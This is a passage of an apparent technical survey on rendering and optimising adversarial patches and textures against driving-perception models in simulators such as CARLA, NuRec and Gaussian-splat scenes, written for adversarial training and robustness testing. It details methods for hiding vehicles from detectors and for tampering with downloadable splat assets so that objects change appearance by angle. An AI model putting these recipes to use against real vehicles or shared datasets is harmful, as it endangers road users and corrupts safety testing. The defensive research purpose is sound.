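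| Speed | About 24 images a second at best in the newest CARLA | Tens of images a second | Slow, with several network passes per image |
| Gradients for a texture | None from the engine | Yes | Not for a texture fixed to an object |
| Closed loop | Yes | Yes, if it renders new images during the drive | Possible, at a low image rate |

For patches and textures, a game engine is the best choice for most of the training. CARLA can change an object's texture while the simulation runs, and Liu and colleagues point out that this makes adversarial training with realistic patterns possible. In one of their demonstrations, an adversarial texture on a simulated Tesla caused a detector to output the label "orange".

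The main weakness of game engines is that their images look artificial. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to hand-made materials, approximate physics and the cost of building detailed models. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that a hand-built scene may not match any real site.

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how a learned generator can work in a closed loop. A simple traffic simulator computes the vehicles' positions. The generator receives the previous image, along with the vehicles' bounding boxes and the lane markings projected into each camera's view. It then draws a realistic street to match. A driving model plans a path from these images, and the traffic simulator moves the car along it.

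The loop runs at two images a second. At 50 km/h, the car covers 6.9 m between images, so the sticker that has to work from 45 m to 20 m would appear in about 4 images instead of the 36 a real camera would record. The generator also has no input for a texture, so a developer can specify where a vehicle is but not the colour of each square in a pattern on its door. A network that redraws the door for every image may also change the pattern from one image to the next. Generators are therefore more useful for varying the surroundings than for placing an attack.

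### How Gaussian splatting represents a scene

Many recent reconstructions use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft, partly transparent blobs called Gaussians. The scene file stores each blob's position, size, rotation, transparency and colour coefficients, as Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*. The coefficients weight spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions of direction, so a blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, which lets the method reproduce reflections.

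The software builds the cloud in four steps:

1. It works out from the recorded images where each camera was and finds a rough set of 3D points. Each point becomes a Gaussian.
2. It renders the cloud from one of the recorded camera positions and compares the result with the real image.
3. It computes how the error depends on each stored value and adjusts all the values slightly, as in the training of a neural network.
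4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times. Li and colleagues use 30,000 rounds for the background of a street.

To render a pixel, the software sorts the blobs that overlap it by depth and blends them from front to back:

$$C=\sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ as seen from the camera, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at this pixel. Suppose the front blob has a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 0.6, and the one behind it has a brightness of 50 and an opacity of 0.9. The front blob contributes 200 × 0.6 = 120 and the other contributes 50 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 18, so the pixel's brightness is 138. The formula also gives the gradient, which an attack can use directly. Raising the front blob's brightness by 10 raises the pixel's brightness by 6, so the gradient is 0.6.

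Moving an object is harder because the basic method has no list of objects, only blobs. It also fits the blobs' colours to photographs, so the colours include the light during the recording. Suppose a parked car faces north and the evening sun lights up its left side. If a developer selects the car's blobs and turns them to face south, the left side stays bright even though it now faces east, away from the sun. The car's old shadow stays on the road because it is part of the road's colours. Driving the car away may leave a hole where it stood, since no camera saw the road underneath.

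DecoupleGS avoids some of these problems by building the background and the vehicles separately. Li and colleagues mask out moving objects in the recordings before they reconstruct the street, and take their cars from a collection of scanned vehicles. Each car has its own coordinate system. To place it in the street, the software applies a rotation $R$ and a shift $t$ to every blob's centre $\mu$ and shape matrix $\Sigma$:

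$$\mu' = R\mu+t,\qquad \Sigma' = R\,\Sigma\,R^{\top}$$

It must also rotate the colour coefficients, or the reflections would point the wrong way. Other traffic follows lanes from a map, which reduces the average position error from 0.48 m to 0.05 m.

The software estimates the local light by averaging the colour coefficients of background blobs near the car, giving more weight to close and visible ones. It then adjusts the car's colours with a formula that Li and colleagues fitted in advance, and darkens the ground under the car to imitate a shadow. Without this relighting step, the angular error of the lighting rises from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees.

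The relighting is approximate. Li and colleagues expect difficulties with shiny surfaces, cast shadows and light that bounces several times, all of which affect how a pattern looks on a car door. The method also handles only rigid objects, so it can't be used for a patterned T-shirt on a walking pedestrian.

DecoupleGS goes from 8.5 to 35.4 images a second in medium traffic by deleting blobs that contribute little and replacing each blob's colour coefficients with the nearest of 1,024 stored sets. This compression barely changes how an ordinary car looks, but it could alter an adversarial texture, so a developer should check that the texture still works afterward.

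Li and colleagues also tested a planner on real images and on rendered versions of the same scenes. Its average path error was 0.76 m on the real images, 0.82 m in DecoupleGS and between 0.94 and 1.15 m in three other reconstruction-based simulators. This is encouraging for ordinary driving, but none of the scenes contained an adversarial pattern.

### Simulators in use in late 2026

Car makers publish little about their internal simulators, so most public evidence is about shared tools. Rubloff reports in *NVIDIA Omniverse NuRec Reaches General Availability* that NVIDIA's NuRec, a set of programs for reconstructing and rendering recorded drives, became generally available in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026), the company published the source code with the October version. Developers can insert their own objects into a reconstructed scene, which makes NuRec a candidate for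 testing adversarial patches.

AlpaSim is an open simulator that runs reconstructed scenes in a closed loop. The research group KE:SAI runs a public challenge on it with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, which it describes in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026). The challenge uses thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. Driving models must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory, and the target is ten plans a second.

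An older benchmark, NAVSIM, also uses Gaussian splatting but renders its extra views before the test begins. It gives more weight to the views closest to where the car would probably have gone. This takes less compute, but the test is not closed-loop.

CARLA is also still in use. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained driving agents entirely in CARLA's maps, in a project by the car-parts supplier Valeo and two research groups (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*, 2026). Learned generators are at an earlier stage. NVIDIA showed one, AlpaDreams, as a research preview in 2026, according to Rubloff's *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*.

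The three kinds are also becoming harder to tell apart. CARLA's documentation describes a setup in which CARLA supplies the map and road users and NuRec returns the images. MattRoweEAIF describes adding Cosmos Transfer1, which restyles CARLA's video according to a text prompt. This could make training images more varied, but because the network redraws the whole image, it may also change the adversarial pattern.

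### Pasting the pattern in or rendering it

Compositing means pasting the pattern into an existing image. The software finds the corners of the target surface in the image, warps the pattern to fit between them and replaces the pixels. This is fast and easy to differentiate, and it also works on real photographs. *REAP* (2023), for example, also adjusts the pasted patch to the lighting in each photograph. Rendering in the scene means giving the pattern to the simulator as an object's texture, so the engine computes its appearance along with the rest of the scene.

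A billboard 7.4 m wide and 3.7 m high illustrates the difference. Its pattern has 300 × 150 squares, each about 2.5 cm wide. A simple model of the pixel value is

$$v=255\,(\rho E+g)^{1/2.2}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the square reflects, $E$ is the light that reaches it relative to full sun, and $g$ is the reflection of the sky on a glossy surface. The exponent approximates the way cameras convert light into brightness levels, and the exposure stays fixed. In this example, the pattern alternates between light squares that reflect 80% of the light and dark squares that reflect 5%.

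| Situation | Light square | Dark square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in with the colours it has in full sun | 230 | 65 | 165 |
| Rendered in shade, with 20% of the light | 111 | 31 | 80 |
| The same, with a glossy coating ($g=0.1$) | 138 | 93 | 45 |
| The same, seen from 49 m | 118 | 118 | 0 |

In the last row, each pixel of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels covers a two-by-two block of squares and records their average. If a van parks in front of the board, the squares it hides don't affect the image. Compositing software can imitate these effects, but someone has to program each one and set its values correctly.

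An optimiser that works on pasted images may rely on contrasts of 165 levels between neighbouring squares, which the camera will not record in the shade. Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters in 20 CARLA scenes that contain a screen under the attacker's control. With a plain green screen, the detector's average precision was 44.7%. A patch optimised without the renderer, and with no limit on its colours, reduced average precision only to 38.7% when CARLA rendered it on the screen. When they fed CARLA's rendered image back into the optimisation at every step, for the same number of steps, average precision fell to 0%.

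The green screen produced 10 false detections on the background, the first patch produced 16, and the second produced 157. A tester who had rendered only the first patch would have concluded that the detector was nearly immune. Optimising and testing only on pasted images is equally misleading, because the attack is then never exposed to shade, gloss or distance.

Compositing is still useful for a quick first search or for producing large amounts of training data, but the images used to test whether an attack or defence works should come from the renderer.

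### CARLA-GeAR

CARLA-GeAR, a tool by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024), creates test datasets with rendered patches for four tasks: semantic segmentation, depth estimation from one camera, 2D object detection, and 3D object detection with a stereo camera. It saves labels in the formats of well-known real datasets, so existing evaluation code works without changes.

The datasets that come with the tool cover ten situations. Nine have billboards at fixed places in one CARLA town, and three of these use two boards at once. The tenth has a patch on the back of a truck, and the tool places the truck at random points on the map with the test car behind it.

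For every image, the tool clears the scene, places the test car within set limits around the patch, adds random vehicles and pedestrians, and saves the image with its labels. It also records the exact positions of the camera and the billboard. This matters for the attack, which combines the two ways of placing a pattern:

1. The tool collects 100 images of the situation without a patch.
2. An optimiser pastes a patch into these images, using the recorded positions to get the perspective right, and adjusts it to increase the model's error.
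3. The tool loads the finished patch into CARLA as a texture and renders 50 test images.
4. It renders the same 50 scenes again with a random pattern, and once more with no patch.

The random pattern is a control, because a large colourful board could cause a network to make errors even without optimisation. Only the difference between the results for the optimised and random patterns measures the attack's effect. All three sets use the same random seed, which keeps the traffic and camera positions identical.

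Nesti and colleagues used the datasets to test defences that do not retrain the model. Three of these defences try to detect patches in an image, mainly by looking for unusually strong activity inside the network. All three did well in most situations but badly on two of the billboards and the truck. One of those billboards has the sun behind it, which may reduce the pattern's contrast and so weaken the activity used to detect the patch.

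Other defences try to mask or smooth the patch. For one segmentation network, the patches had little effect in six of the ten situations, and in those six the defence did more harm than the attack. This is a reason to test any defence on clean scenes and failed attacks too. None of the attacks was designed with the defences in mind, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against all of them.

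To label a scene, the tool can take the exact 3D box of every object from CARLA, but it has to estimate which objects the camera can see. Nesti and colleagues found that the labels were often too fine-grained, and average precision changed little even when patches visibly changed the detector's output. If the labels include a car that is almost entirely behind a wall, the detector is penalized for missing it with or without a patch. A developer should exclude such objects before training, since they would also teach the model to report cars it cannot see.

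On a desktop with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, 50 images took about eight minutes, or roughly 10 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 training images would take 11 days. Newer hardware and several simulators running in parallel would shorten this, but rendering a new image for every step of an attack is still slow.

Weather had little effect on the attacks, although the comparison left out night, fog and heavy rain. Nesti and colleagues also warn that CARLA's images clearly differ from real ones and that its towns are too limited to represent driving in general. Other researchers have since used the tool, and *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested a defence on one of its double billboards.

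### GARD and Armory

Much of the earlier work on attacks in CARLA came out of Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. GARD funded defences and shared tools, including Armory, a testbed that runs an attack and a defence under fixed settings so that other teams can repeat the test. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the programme began from the view that existing defences were brittle because they focused on individual attacks and were weakly tested.

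The CARLA tests included object detection from street level and from overhead, and tracking several objects through a video. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* give results for two standard patch attacks, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch. The scores below are for undefended models, and each row covers 20 test items.

| Test | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
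|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, camera | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Street level, camera and depth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Overhead, camera | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Overhead, camera and depth | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Tracking | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The detection rows show mean average precision. The tracking score, HOTA, combines how well the model finds objects with how well it follows each one from frame to frame.

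Much of the damage came from false detections. In the street-level camera test, Adversarial Patch raised the number of false detections from about 4 to 43 per image, while the share of real objects detected fell only from 82% to 57%. Both kinds of error lower the same score, but a planner would react differently to 40 phantom cars than to one missed pedestrian.

The camera-only tests used JPEG compression as a defence, on the theory that it removes fine patterns. Compression made the tracker worse, lowering its score from 0.55 to 0.42 without an attack and from 0.48 to 0.34 under Robust DPatch. Armory has no results for JPEG against the stronger attack, because that attack needs gradients and the software could not compute them through the compression. An attacker can approximate those gradients, so the missing results are not evidence that the defence works.

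Xu and colleagues note that GARD's overhead test, where the score dropped from 0.65 to 0.05, used only composited patches. Their own patch, optimised without the renderer, had little effect once CARLA rendered it. The two experiments used different images, so the scores are not directly comparable, but GARD's drop probably overstates the effect the same patch would have on a surface in the scene.

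The original Armory is now mainly of historical interest. According to its code page, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, it is only for GARD participants, and others should use its successor, armory-library.

### When the simulator is wrong

A fault in the simulator can look like a successful attack. According to NVIDIA's notes for the October version of NuRec, if a program asks NuRec to render a scene with one car in a new position and lists only that car in the request, NuRec leaves out every other road user and still reports that the rendering succeeded. If a developer moves a car with an adversarial texture next to a pedestrian this way and the detector finds no pedestrian, the test would count this as a successful attack, although the image contained no pedestrian.

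The same version returns a badly smeared image, again without an error message, if the camera position contains an invalid number. This version also fixed two older faults that could affect adversarial training. One matched box labels to the wrong images, so the model would have trained on wrong labels. The other read colour coefficients from certain splat files in the wrong order, so objects could have had the wrong colours from some angles. Developers should record the exact version they use, because NVIDIA warns that its September release does not exactly reproduce reconstructions from August.

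The simplest safeguard is to render every scene without the attack as well. If the model already misses the pedestrian in that version, the miss does not count as a success for the attack. The tester should also check that each labeled object covers a minimum number of pixels in the attacked image, which would detect NuRec's omission of the pedestrian.

Someone may also have deliberately tampered with an asset. Many splat scenes and objects are available for download, and because their colours depend on the viewing direction, an object can look normal from one side and different from another. Hull and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called CLOAK. They trained a splat model of a car on 210 images. The car looked normal in 110 of them, had the texture of a road in 80 overhead views, and showed a stop sign in 20 views from behind. The YOLOv8 detector found the car in 80 of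 the 110 normal views but missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

Part of that effect may come from the angle. In later tests by the same group, YOLOv8 reached an average precision of only 0.31 on an untouched car from above. Those tests are in *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares each tampered object with its original. Here the attacker has only the downloaded file and no access to the detector or the original photographs. The attack has three steps:

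1. Render the object from about 25 viewpoints in the chosen range of angles.
2. Use an image generator to change its appearance in those images, for example from a car to grass.
3. Train the splat file further on the edited images, and on unedited images from all other angles so that the object still looks normal there.

This takes about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics card. Among views where a detector had found the original object, the attack succeeded in 65% for a car disguised as grass, 51% for a car disguised as road, and 59% for a stop sign with a clock face. The rates for individual detectors ranged from 11% to 100%. Two existing defences restored only 6.1% and 2.5% of the lost detections on average.

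The attack is purely digital, so it spoils the simulator's data rather than directly endangering a car on the road. Hull and colleagues also made a stop sign look like a 50 speed limit sign from certain angles. If a developer trains on that asset, the simulator still labels every image "stop sign", and the model learns that a speed limit sign means stop. In a test, the same asset would make a sound model appear to fail.

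A developer can check a downloaded object for such patterns before using it by rendering it every 15 degrees around and at six heights. This produces 144 images, which a person can look through in a few minutes. Spherical harmonics change smoothly with direction, so a hidden pattern is usually visible over a range of angles and is unlikely to fall between two of these views. If the developer then records the file's checksum, they can confirm that later tests use the asset that passed the inspection.

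## Computing the attack through the renderer

Adversarial training needs a large supply of strong attacks, because the model changes with every weight update and a pattern computed against old weights may stop working. Gradients make attacks cheap. When the attacker can change pixels directly, projected gradient descent needs only a few steps per image. A roadside attacker instead changes a texture $T$, and the model sees the image $x=R(T,e)$ that the renderer $R$ makes of it under conditions $e$, such as the weather and the camera's position. The gradient for the texture is then a product:

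$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial T}$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial x$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and any deep-learning library can compute it with one backward pass through the model. The factor $\partial x/\partial T$ measures how each pixel changes with each colour in the texture, but game engines do not compute it.

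A developer could estimate the missing factor by changing one colour value slightly, rendering again and comparing the images. But a texture of 64 × 64 squares has 12,288 colour values, so each gradient would take 12,288 extra images. At 24 images a second, each step would take eight and a half minutes, and an attack of 500 steps would take about three days. A renderer that supplies gradients needs only one image and one backward pass per step.

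### Search without gradients

The earliest work in CARLA did not use gradients. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) added black lines to the simulated road and searched for positions and angles that made a driving model leave its lane or crash. The model turned camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They could score a pattern only by letting the car drive over it, which took 20 to 40 seconds.

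A single line has two parameters, and a coarse grid has about 375 points. Two independent lines have four parameters and a grid of 12,960 points, which would take three to six days to search at that speed. Boloor and colleagues estimate 45 days for a naive search, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Either is too long for one attack on one stretch of road.

They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the patterns tried so far. The model predicts the score of any untried pattern and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then tries the pattern with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. After 400 random drives and 600 guided ones, it had found more successful patterns than a grid or random search of the same length.

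Bayesian optimisation still struggles when there are many parameters, and a texture has thousands. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, compared Bayesian optimisation with a gradient method on 40 CARLA scenarios, with 1,000 iterations for each. With one coloured rectangle on the road (7 parameters), the two did about equally well. The car's average deviation from its normal path was 0.85 for the Bayesian search and 0.89 for the gradient method. With five rectangles (35 parameters), the Bayesian search was still at 0.84, while the gradient method reached 1.33.

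One way to search textures anyway is to make them simpler. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, searched for a small mosaic and repeated it over a whole car. In their best setting, the mosaic had 16 × 16 squares. They started from 100 random mosaics, kept the best and changed them at random. When a change lowered the detector's score, they tried further changes in the same direction. With their settings, finding one texture requires scoring at least 1,600 mosaics from 16 camera positions each, or more than 25,000 images.

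The detector found a plain black car in 91% of the test images, cars with random mosaics in 57% and the car with the optimised mosaic in 39%. Random mosaics therefore account for about two-thirds of the drop, and optimising the mosaic by search accounts for the other third. Search is still useful where no gradient exists, for example when a rule-based planner decides whether to brake.

### Compositing and expectation over transformation

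The easiest way to get a gradient is to replace the engine with a formula simple enough to differentiate. For a flat patch, a single 3 × 3 matrix, called a homography, maps each point on the patch to its place in the image. The developer can compute this matrix from the positions of the patch and the camera.

Yang and colleagues combine the homography with a colour correction. In slightly simplified form, the new value of a pixel $n$ is

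$$I(n)=\big(1-V(n)\big)\,\tilde I(n)+V(n)\,\big(C\,c+b\big)$$

Here $\tilde I(n)$ is the pixel in the recorded image, and $V(n)$ is 1 where the pattern covers the pixel, 0 where it does not, and between 0 and 1 at the pattern's edges. The pattern's colour at that point is $c$, and the matrix $C$ and offset $b$ convert it into the colour the camera would record in this light. The gradient is therefore $C$, the change in the pixel per unit change in $c$.

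A pattern optimised for one image usually fails in the next, where the distance, angle and light are different. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. The attack optimises the average over many conditions:

$$\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\Big[L\big(\theta,R(T,e),y_e\big)-\lambda\,d\big(R(T,e),R(T_0,e)\big)\Big]$$

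- $P$ is the distribution of conditions from the threat model, and $e$ is one draw from it, with its own viewpoint, lighting and background.
- $R(T,e)$ is the image of the texture under those conditions.
- $L$ is the attacker's objective. For a developer, it is usually the model's loss on the correct answer $y_e$. Athalye and colleagues used the log-probability of a wrong class that they had chosen.
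- $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original texture $T_0$. It compares the two rendered images, because the camera sees those and not the texture file. Athalye and colleagues measured $d$ in a colour space designed to match human vision.
- $\lambda$ sets how much a visible change costs the attacker. For a patch that may have any colour, $\lambda$ is 0.

Averaging over all conditions is infeasible, so each step samples a few and averages their gradients. Suppose brightening one square of the pattern raises the loss by 0.3 in a shaded view but lowers it by 0.2 in a sunny one. The average is +0.05, so the step brightens the square, even though this makes the pattern slightly less effective in the sun. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step. Setting up new views took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of the views from the step before.

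They applied this to ten simulated 3D objects, with 20 target classes each. On average, the classifier assigned the chosen wrong class in 83.4% of random views. They also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the texture, which matters when choosing $P$ for training. If $P$ covers conditions that the threat model excludes, the attack uses some of the allowed texture change on them, and the model trains on weaker patterns than it will meet. If $P$ is too narrow, the patterns work only from a few positions.

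In driving, the viewpoints also depend on what the model does, and it may steer back after a pattern has turned the car slightly. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by recording three drives without a pattern: one normal, one with small random deviations to the left and one with small random deviations to the right. They optimised patterns meant to push the car right on the normal drive and the one that deviated right, and patterns meant to push it left on the normal drive and the one that deviated left. With five rectangles, using all three drives instead of only the normal one raised the average penalty for traffic violations and collisions from 4.17 to 6.65.

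The gradient method needed 61 simulator runs per scenario (36 to calibrate the geometry, 22 to calibrate the colours and 3 to record clean images), while the Bayesian search needed 1,000. In total, the gradient method took up to 2.5 hours and the Bayesian search took 7 to 25 hours. The patterns also worked in weather they had not been optimised for, but less well. The penalty was 5.26 on a rainy noon and 4.37 at sunset.

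A single colour correction for a whole scene still cannot reproduce a tree's shadow across half the patch. This is why patches optimised without the renderer can fail in the engine, as Xu and colleagues found.

### Engine forwards, approximation backwards

Xu and colleagues solved this by using two renderers. The engine makes the image that the model sees, and a simple differentiable renderer $r$ supplies only the gradient:

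$$x=r(T)+\mathrm{sg}\big[R(T,e)-r(T)\big]$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, short for stop-gradient, leaves its contents unchanged when the software computes the image, but the software treats them as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose the simple renderer gives a pixel a brightness of 180, while the engine gives it 96 because the patch is in the shade. The bracket is −84, and the model receives 180 − 84 = 96, exactly as in the engine. Because −84 is treated as a constant, the gradient goes through $r$ to the texture. This method is called the straight-through estimator. For flat patches, $r$ can be as simple as a perspective transformation.

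Xu and colleagues argue that the approximate gradient always has the right sign, since brightening a point on the patch also brightens it in the camera image. This holds for a single pixel, but one square of a texture often covers several pixels. Suppose a square lies half in the sun and half in the shade, where the camera records only 20% of any change. The pixel gradients add up to −0.3 in the sunny half and +0.5 in the shaded half. The simple renderer leaves out the shade and gives a total of +0.2, so the attack brightens the square. The true total is −0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the attack should have darkened the square. Such errors probably do little harm in evenly lit scenes, but they could matter for a car body with strong highlights.

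The two renderers must also place the patch on the same pixels. If a lamp post hides part of the patch, the simple renderer still treats the post's pixels as part of the patch's texture. A developer can prevent this by using the simulator's exact pixel labels to set the gradient to zero wherever another object covers the patch.

The earlier results from the 20 CARLA scenes showed how much the method gains without a limit on the patch's colours. Tighter limits show how strong it is:

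| Limit on each colour value | Average precision | False detections on background | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.3% | 15 | 306 |
| 2 levels of 255 | 33.2% | 44 | 342 |
| 4 levels | 17.1% | 86 | 391 |
| 8 levels | 4.2% | 110 | 436 |

Even the patch limited to changes of 2 levels did more damage than the unlimited patch that Xu and colleagues optimised without the renderer. All these figures come from one detector that recognises only vehicles and pedestrians. Xu and colleagues left combining the method with expectation over transformation to future work, so the results do not show whether such faint patches would still work as an approaching car's viewpoint changes.

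Each step needs a new image from the engine. At 24 images a second, 500 steps take about 21 seconds with one view per step and 14 minutes with 40. This is fast enough for a test set but slow for training, where the developer needs thousands of patterns.

### Learned renderers

Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the engine. The developer renders the training images with the engine once, and the network then supplies both images and gradients. Most of this work is about adversarial textures for whole cars, which have curved and shiny surfaces that a homography cannot model.

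The first such attack, CAMOU, trained one network to imitate the renderer and the detector together. When Wu and colleagues tried to rebuild CAMOU, their network was accurate only for a small range of colours. After a few steps, the attack fooled the network but not the real detector. CAMOU's code and details were not public, so their version may have differed from the original, but any learned renderer can fail in this way.

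Later methods give the network an easier job. *DTA* and its successor, which Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, describe, leave the detector out of the imitation and work as follows:

1. CARLA renders the car in a reference colour, along with a depth image and a mask that marks the car's pixels.
2. A fixed formula projects the texture onto the car's surface.
3. The network combines the projected texture with the reference image and outputs the car as it would look with that texture in that light.
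4. The software pastes this car back into the original background and passes the image to the detector.

To train the network, the developer renders the same scenes with cars of different colours. In *ACTIVE*, nine colours were enough for the network to reproduce 50 others well.

Suryanto and colleagues tested how effective each attack remained when moved from the renderer that computed it to the engine. They used the detector YOLOv3, which had an average precision of 99.6% on the untouched car. *DAS* and *FCA* are older attacks that used a plain mesh renderer without reflections.

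| Attack | Renderer | Precision in that renderer | Precision in Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAS* | Plain mesh | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| *FCA* | Plain mesh | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| *DTA* | Learned, simple projection | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| *ACTIVE* | Learned, projection from three directions | 1.3% | 7.3% |

*FCA* looks like a strong attack in its own renderer but has almost no effect in the engine, where reflections hide much of the pattern. A larger test from many camera positions suggests that a gradient from a poor renderer can be worse than none. YOLOv3's precision was 76.9% on cars with the *FCA* texture, 70.0% with random textures, about 58% with the mosaic search of Wu and colleagues, and 19.5% with *ACTIVE*. Suryanto and colleagues, who developed *DTA* and *ACTIVE*, ran the comparison, but *FCA* loses too much of its effect between the two renderers for their involvement to explain the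 loss.

*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu et al., 2024) returned to the mesh renderer and added lighting with a network. The mesh renderer computes the car's shape and the position of every part of the texture. The network estimates two maps from the engine's image of a white car. The software multiplies the rendered pixels by the first map, which roughly corresponds to the amount of light on the surface, then adds the second, which roughly corresponds to the reflections.

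The comparison of the two renderers used images from one kind of weather and from 16 kinds, including fog and night. The figures are YOLOv3's average precision, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Images used for the attack | Mesh renderer alone | With learned light |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 60% | 42% |
| 16 kinds of weather | 64% | 30% |

More varied weather made the attack stronger only with the renderer that could reproduce that weather. The plain mesh renderer put a brightly lit car in front of a foggy street, so the optimiser used images that could not occur in reality. A developer who widens the distribution $P$ should therefore first check that the renderer can show the new conditions.

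Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*. They found that many points on the texture map received no gradients through the old renderer and so kept their random starting colours, and they fixed this. They also varied the camera positions more and gave the car a sticker-like surface. With these better images, even the plain mesh renderer reduced YOLOv3's precision to 7.8%, compared with 1.4% for the earlier version with learned light and 1.0% for the corrected one. Better images may therefore provide much of the advantage that seemed to come from the renderer.

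Learned renderers take a lot of data and computing time to prepare. The extended method used 73,728 CARLA images to train the network for one car. Zhou and colleagues cut the time for one pass through the training images from 120 minutes to 9, so 40 passes take about six hours. Each new vehicle needs further training, but starting from a network already trained on several objects cut the number of passes from 26 to 5 for one small car and from 51 to 10 for an off-road vehicle. The total training time is still considerable for a training set with dozens of vehicle models.

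Some newer work replaces the geometric part. *CNCA* (2024) combines PyTorch3D, a public differentiable renderer, with a learned network for light. *R-PGA* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting with adjustable light, which provides gradients without a learned imitation of the engine. DAGGER, an attack by Hull and colleagues, extends projected gradient descent to splat scenes and changes the scene's stored values directly. To use such an attack for training, a developer would have to restrict it to the colours of one surface, because it could otherwise change things no roadside attacker can reach.

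### UNDREAM

*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) presents UNDREAM, a tool that connects Unreal Engine 5 to Mitsuba, a differentiable ray-tracing renderer. UNDREAM works on the same principle as the straight-through method, but it can handle curved objects and does not need a network trained for each object.

Before the attack, UNDREAM reads the positions of the camera and the object from each frame of an Unreal sequence and builds a matching Mitsuba scene. The two programs use different axes, rotations and units, so a mistake here would send gradients to the wrong part of the texture. To check the conversion, the tool renders the object in plain white in Mitsuba. The attack then repeats these steps:

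1. Unreal Engine renders the sequence with the current texture on the object.
2. The model under attack makes its predictions on these images.
3. The software computes the loss and its gradient for every pixel.
4. Mitsuba takes over these pixel gradients and computes the gradient for the texture.
5. The attack, for example projected gradient descent, updates the texture.
6. UNDREAM loads the new texture into Unreal Engine, and the next round begins.

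Phute and colleagues report that classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5% and detection from 100% to 6.9%. The second figure does not match their results table, where the lowest detection score is 14.3%. The table also shows that the attacks achieved their strongest results only when they could change every colour value by up to 255 levels, which is effectively no limit. With a limit of 50 levels, classification accuracy was 33.0%, and detection was 45.3% or 40.2% depending on the attack.

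These figures come from one model, DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the demonstrations cover two scenes, a park and a city. The table has no random texture as a control. The results show that the loop works, but they are weak evidence of how strong its attacks are compared with those from other methods.

The gradient is also less exact than the image. Mitsuba does not support complex weather, so in rain or fog the backward pass must still use a simplified scene. The attack also changes only the parts of the texture that the camera sees, as Phute and colleagues observed on a sphere. If the recorded sequence shows a car only from behind, its sides keep their starting colours.

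For training, a sensible compromise is to compute most patterns by compositing or with a learned renderer, refine some with the engine in the loop, and render all of them in the engine before the model trains on them. The developer can then discard patterns that lose their effect when rendered in the engine.

### Attacking the detector or the car's motion

The natural objective for an attack used to train a perception model is a loss on the model's own output, because the simulator supplies the correct label for every image and computing the gradient takes only one pass through one network.

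The general training loss is often a poor choice because it does not distinguish between missed objects and false detections. In the CARLA scenes of Xu and colleagues, an attack that maximised this loss produced many of both. If the threat is a hidden car, the loss should measure only whether the detector still finds that car. *RAUCA* multiplies three numbers for every predicted box: its overlap with the true box, the confidence that it contains an object, and the confidence that the object is a car. The attack then lowers the largest product $s$ by minimising $-\log(1-s)$. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and both confidences at 0.9 has $s=0.65$ and a loss of 1.04. If the pattern lowers both confidences to 0.3, $s$ falls to 0.07 and the loss to 0.07.

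A detector that reports a truck also satisfies this loss, but a planner would normally brake for a truck too. *ACTIVE* lowers the confidence for all classes so that the detector reports nothing there. This fits a threat model in which the attacker wants a collision.

Attacking the car's motion is better for testing a whole driving agent, and it is the only option for a model that outputs steering without reporting objects. It also avoids using the budget on errors that would not affect the planner's output. Wong and colleagues define separate objectives for stopping and for steering. Their steering loss adds up the differences between the planned speed and a target speed and between the planned direction and a target angle. *Off the Rails* (2026) optimises one patch, placed on other vehicles, over all the scenes of a recorded drive to maximise a loss on the planner's output.

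The difficulty is that a crash either happens or does not, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow. The attack needs a smoother substitute, and the obvious one can fail. Boloor and colleagues compared three in the Bayesian search. They counted how many of the 600 guided drives through a right-hand bend ended in a collision:

| What the search maximised | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|
| Total steering to one side | 9.5% |
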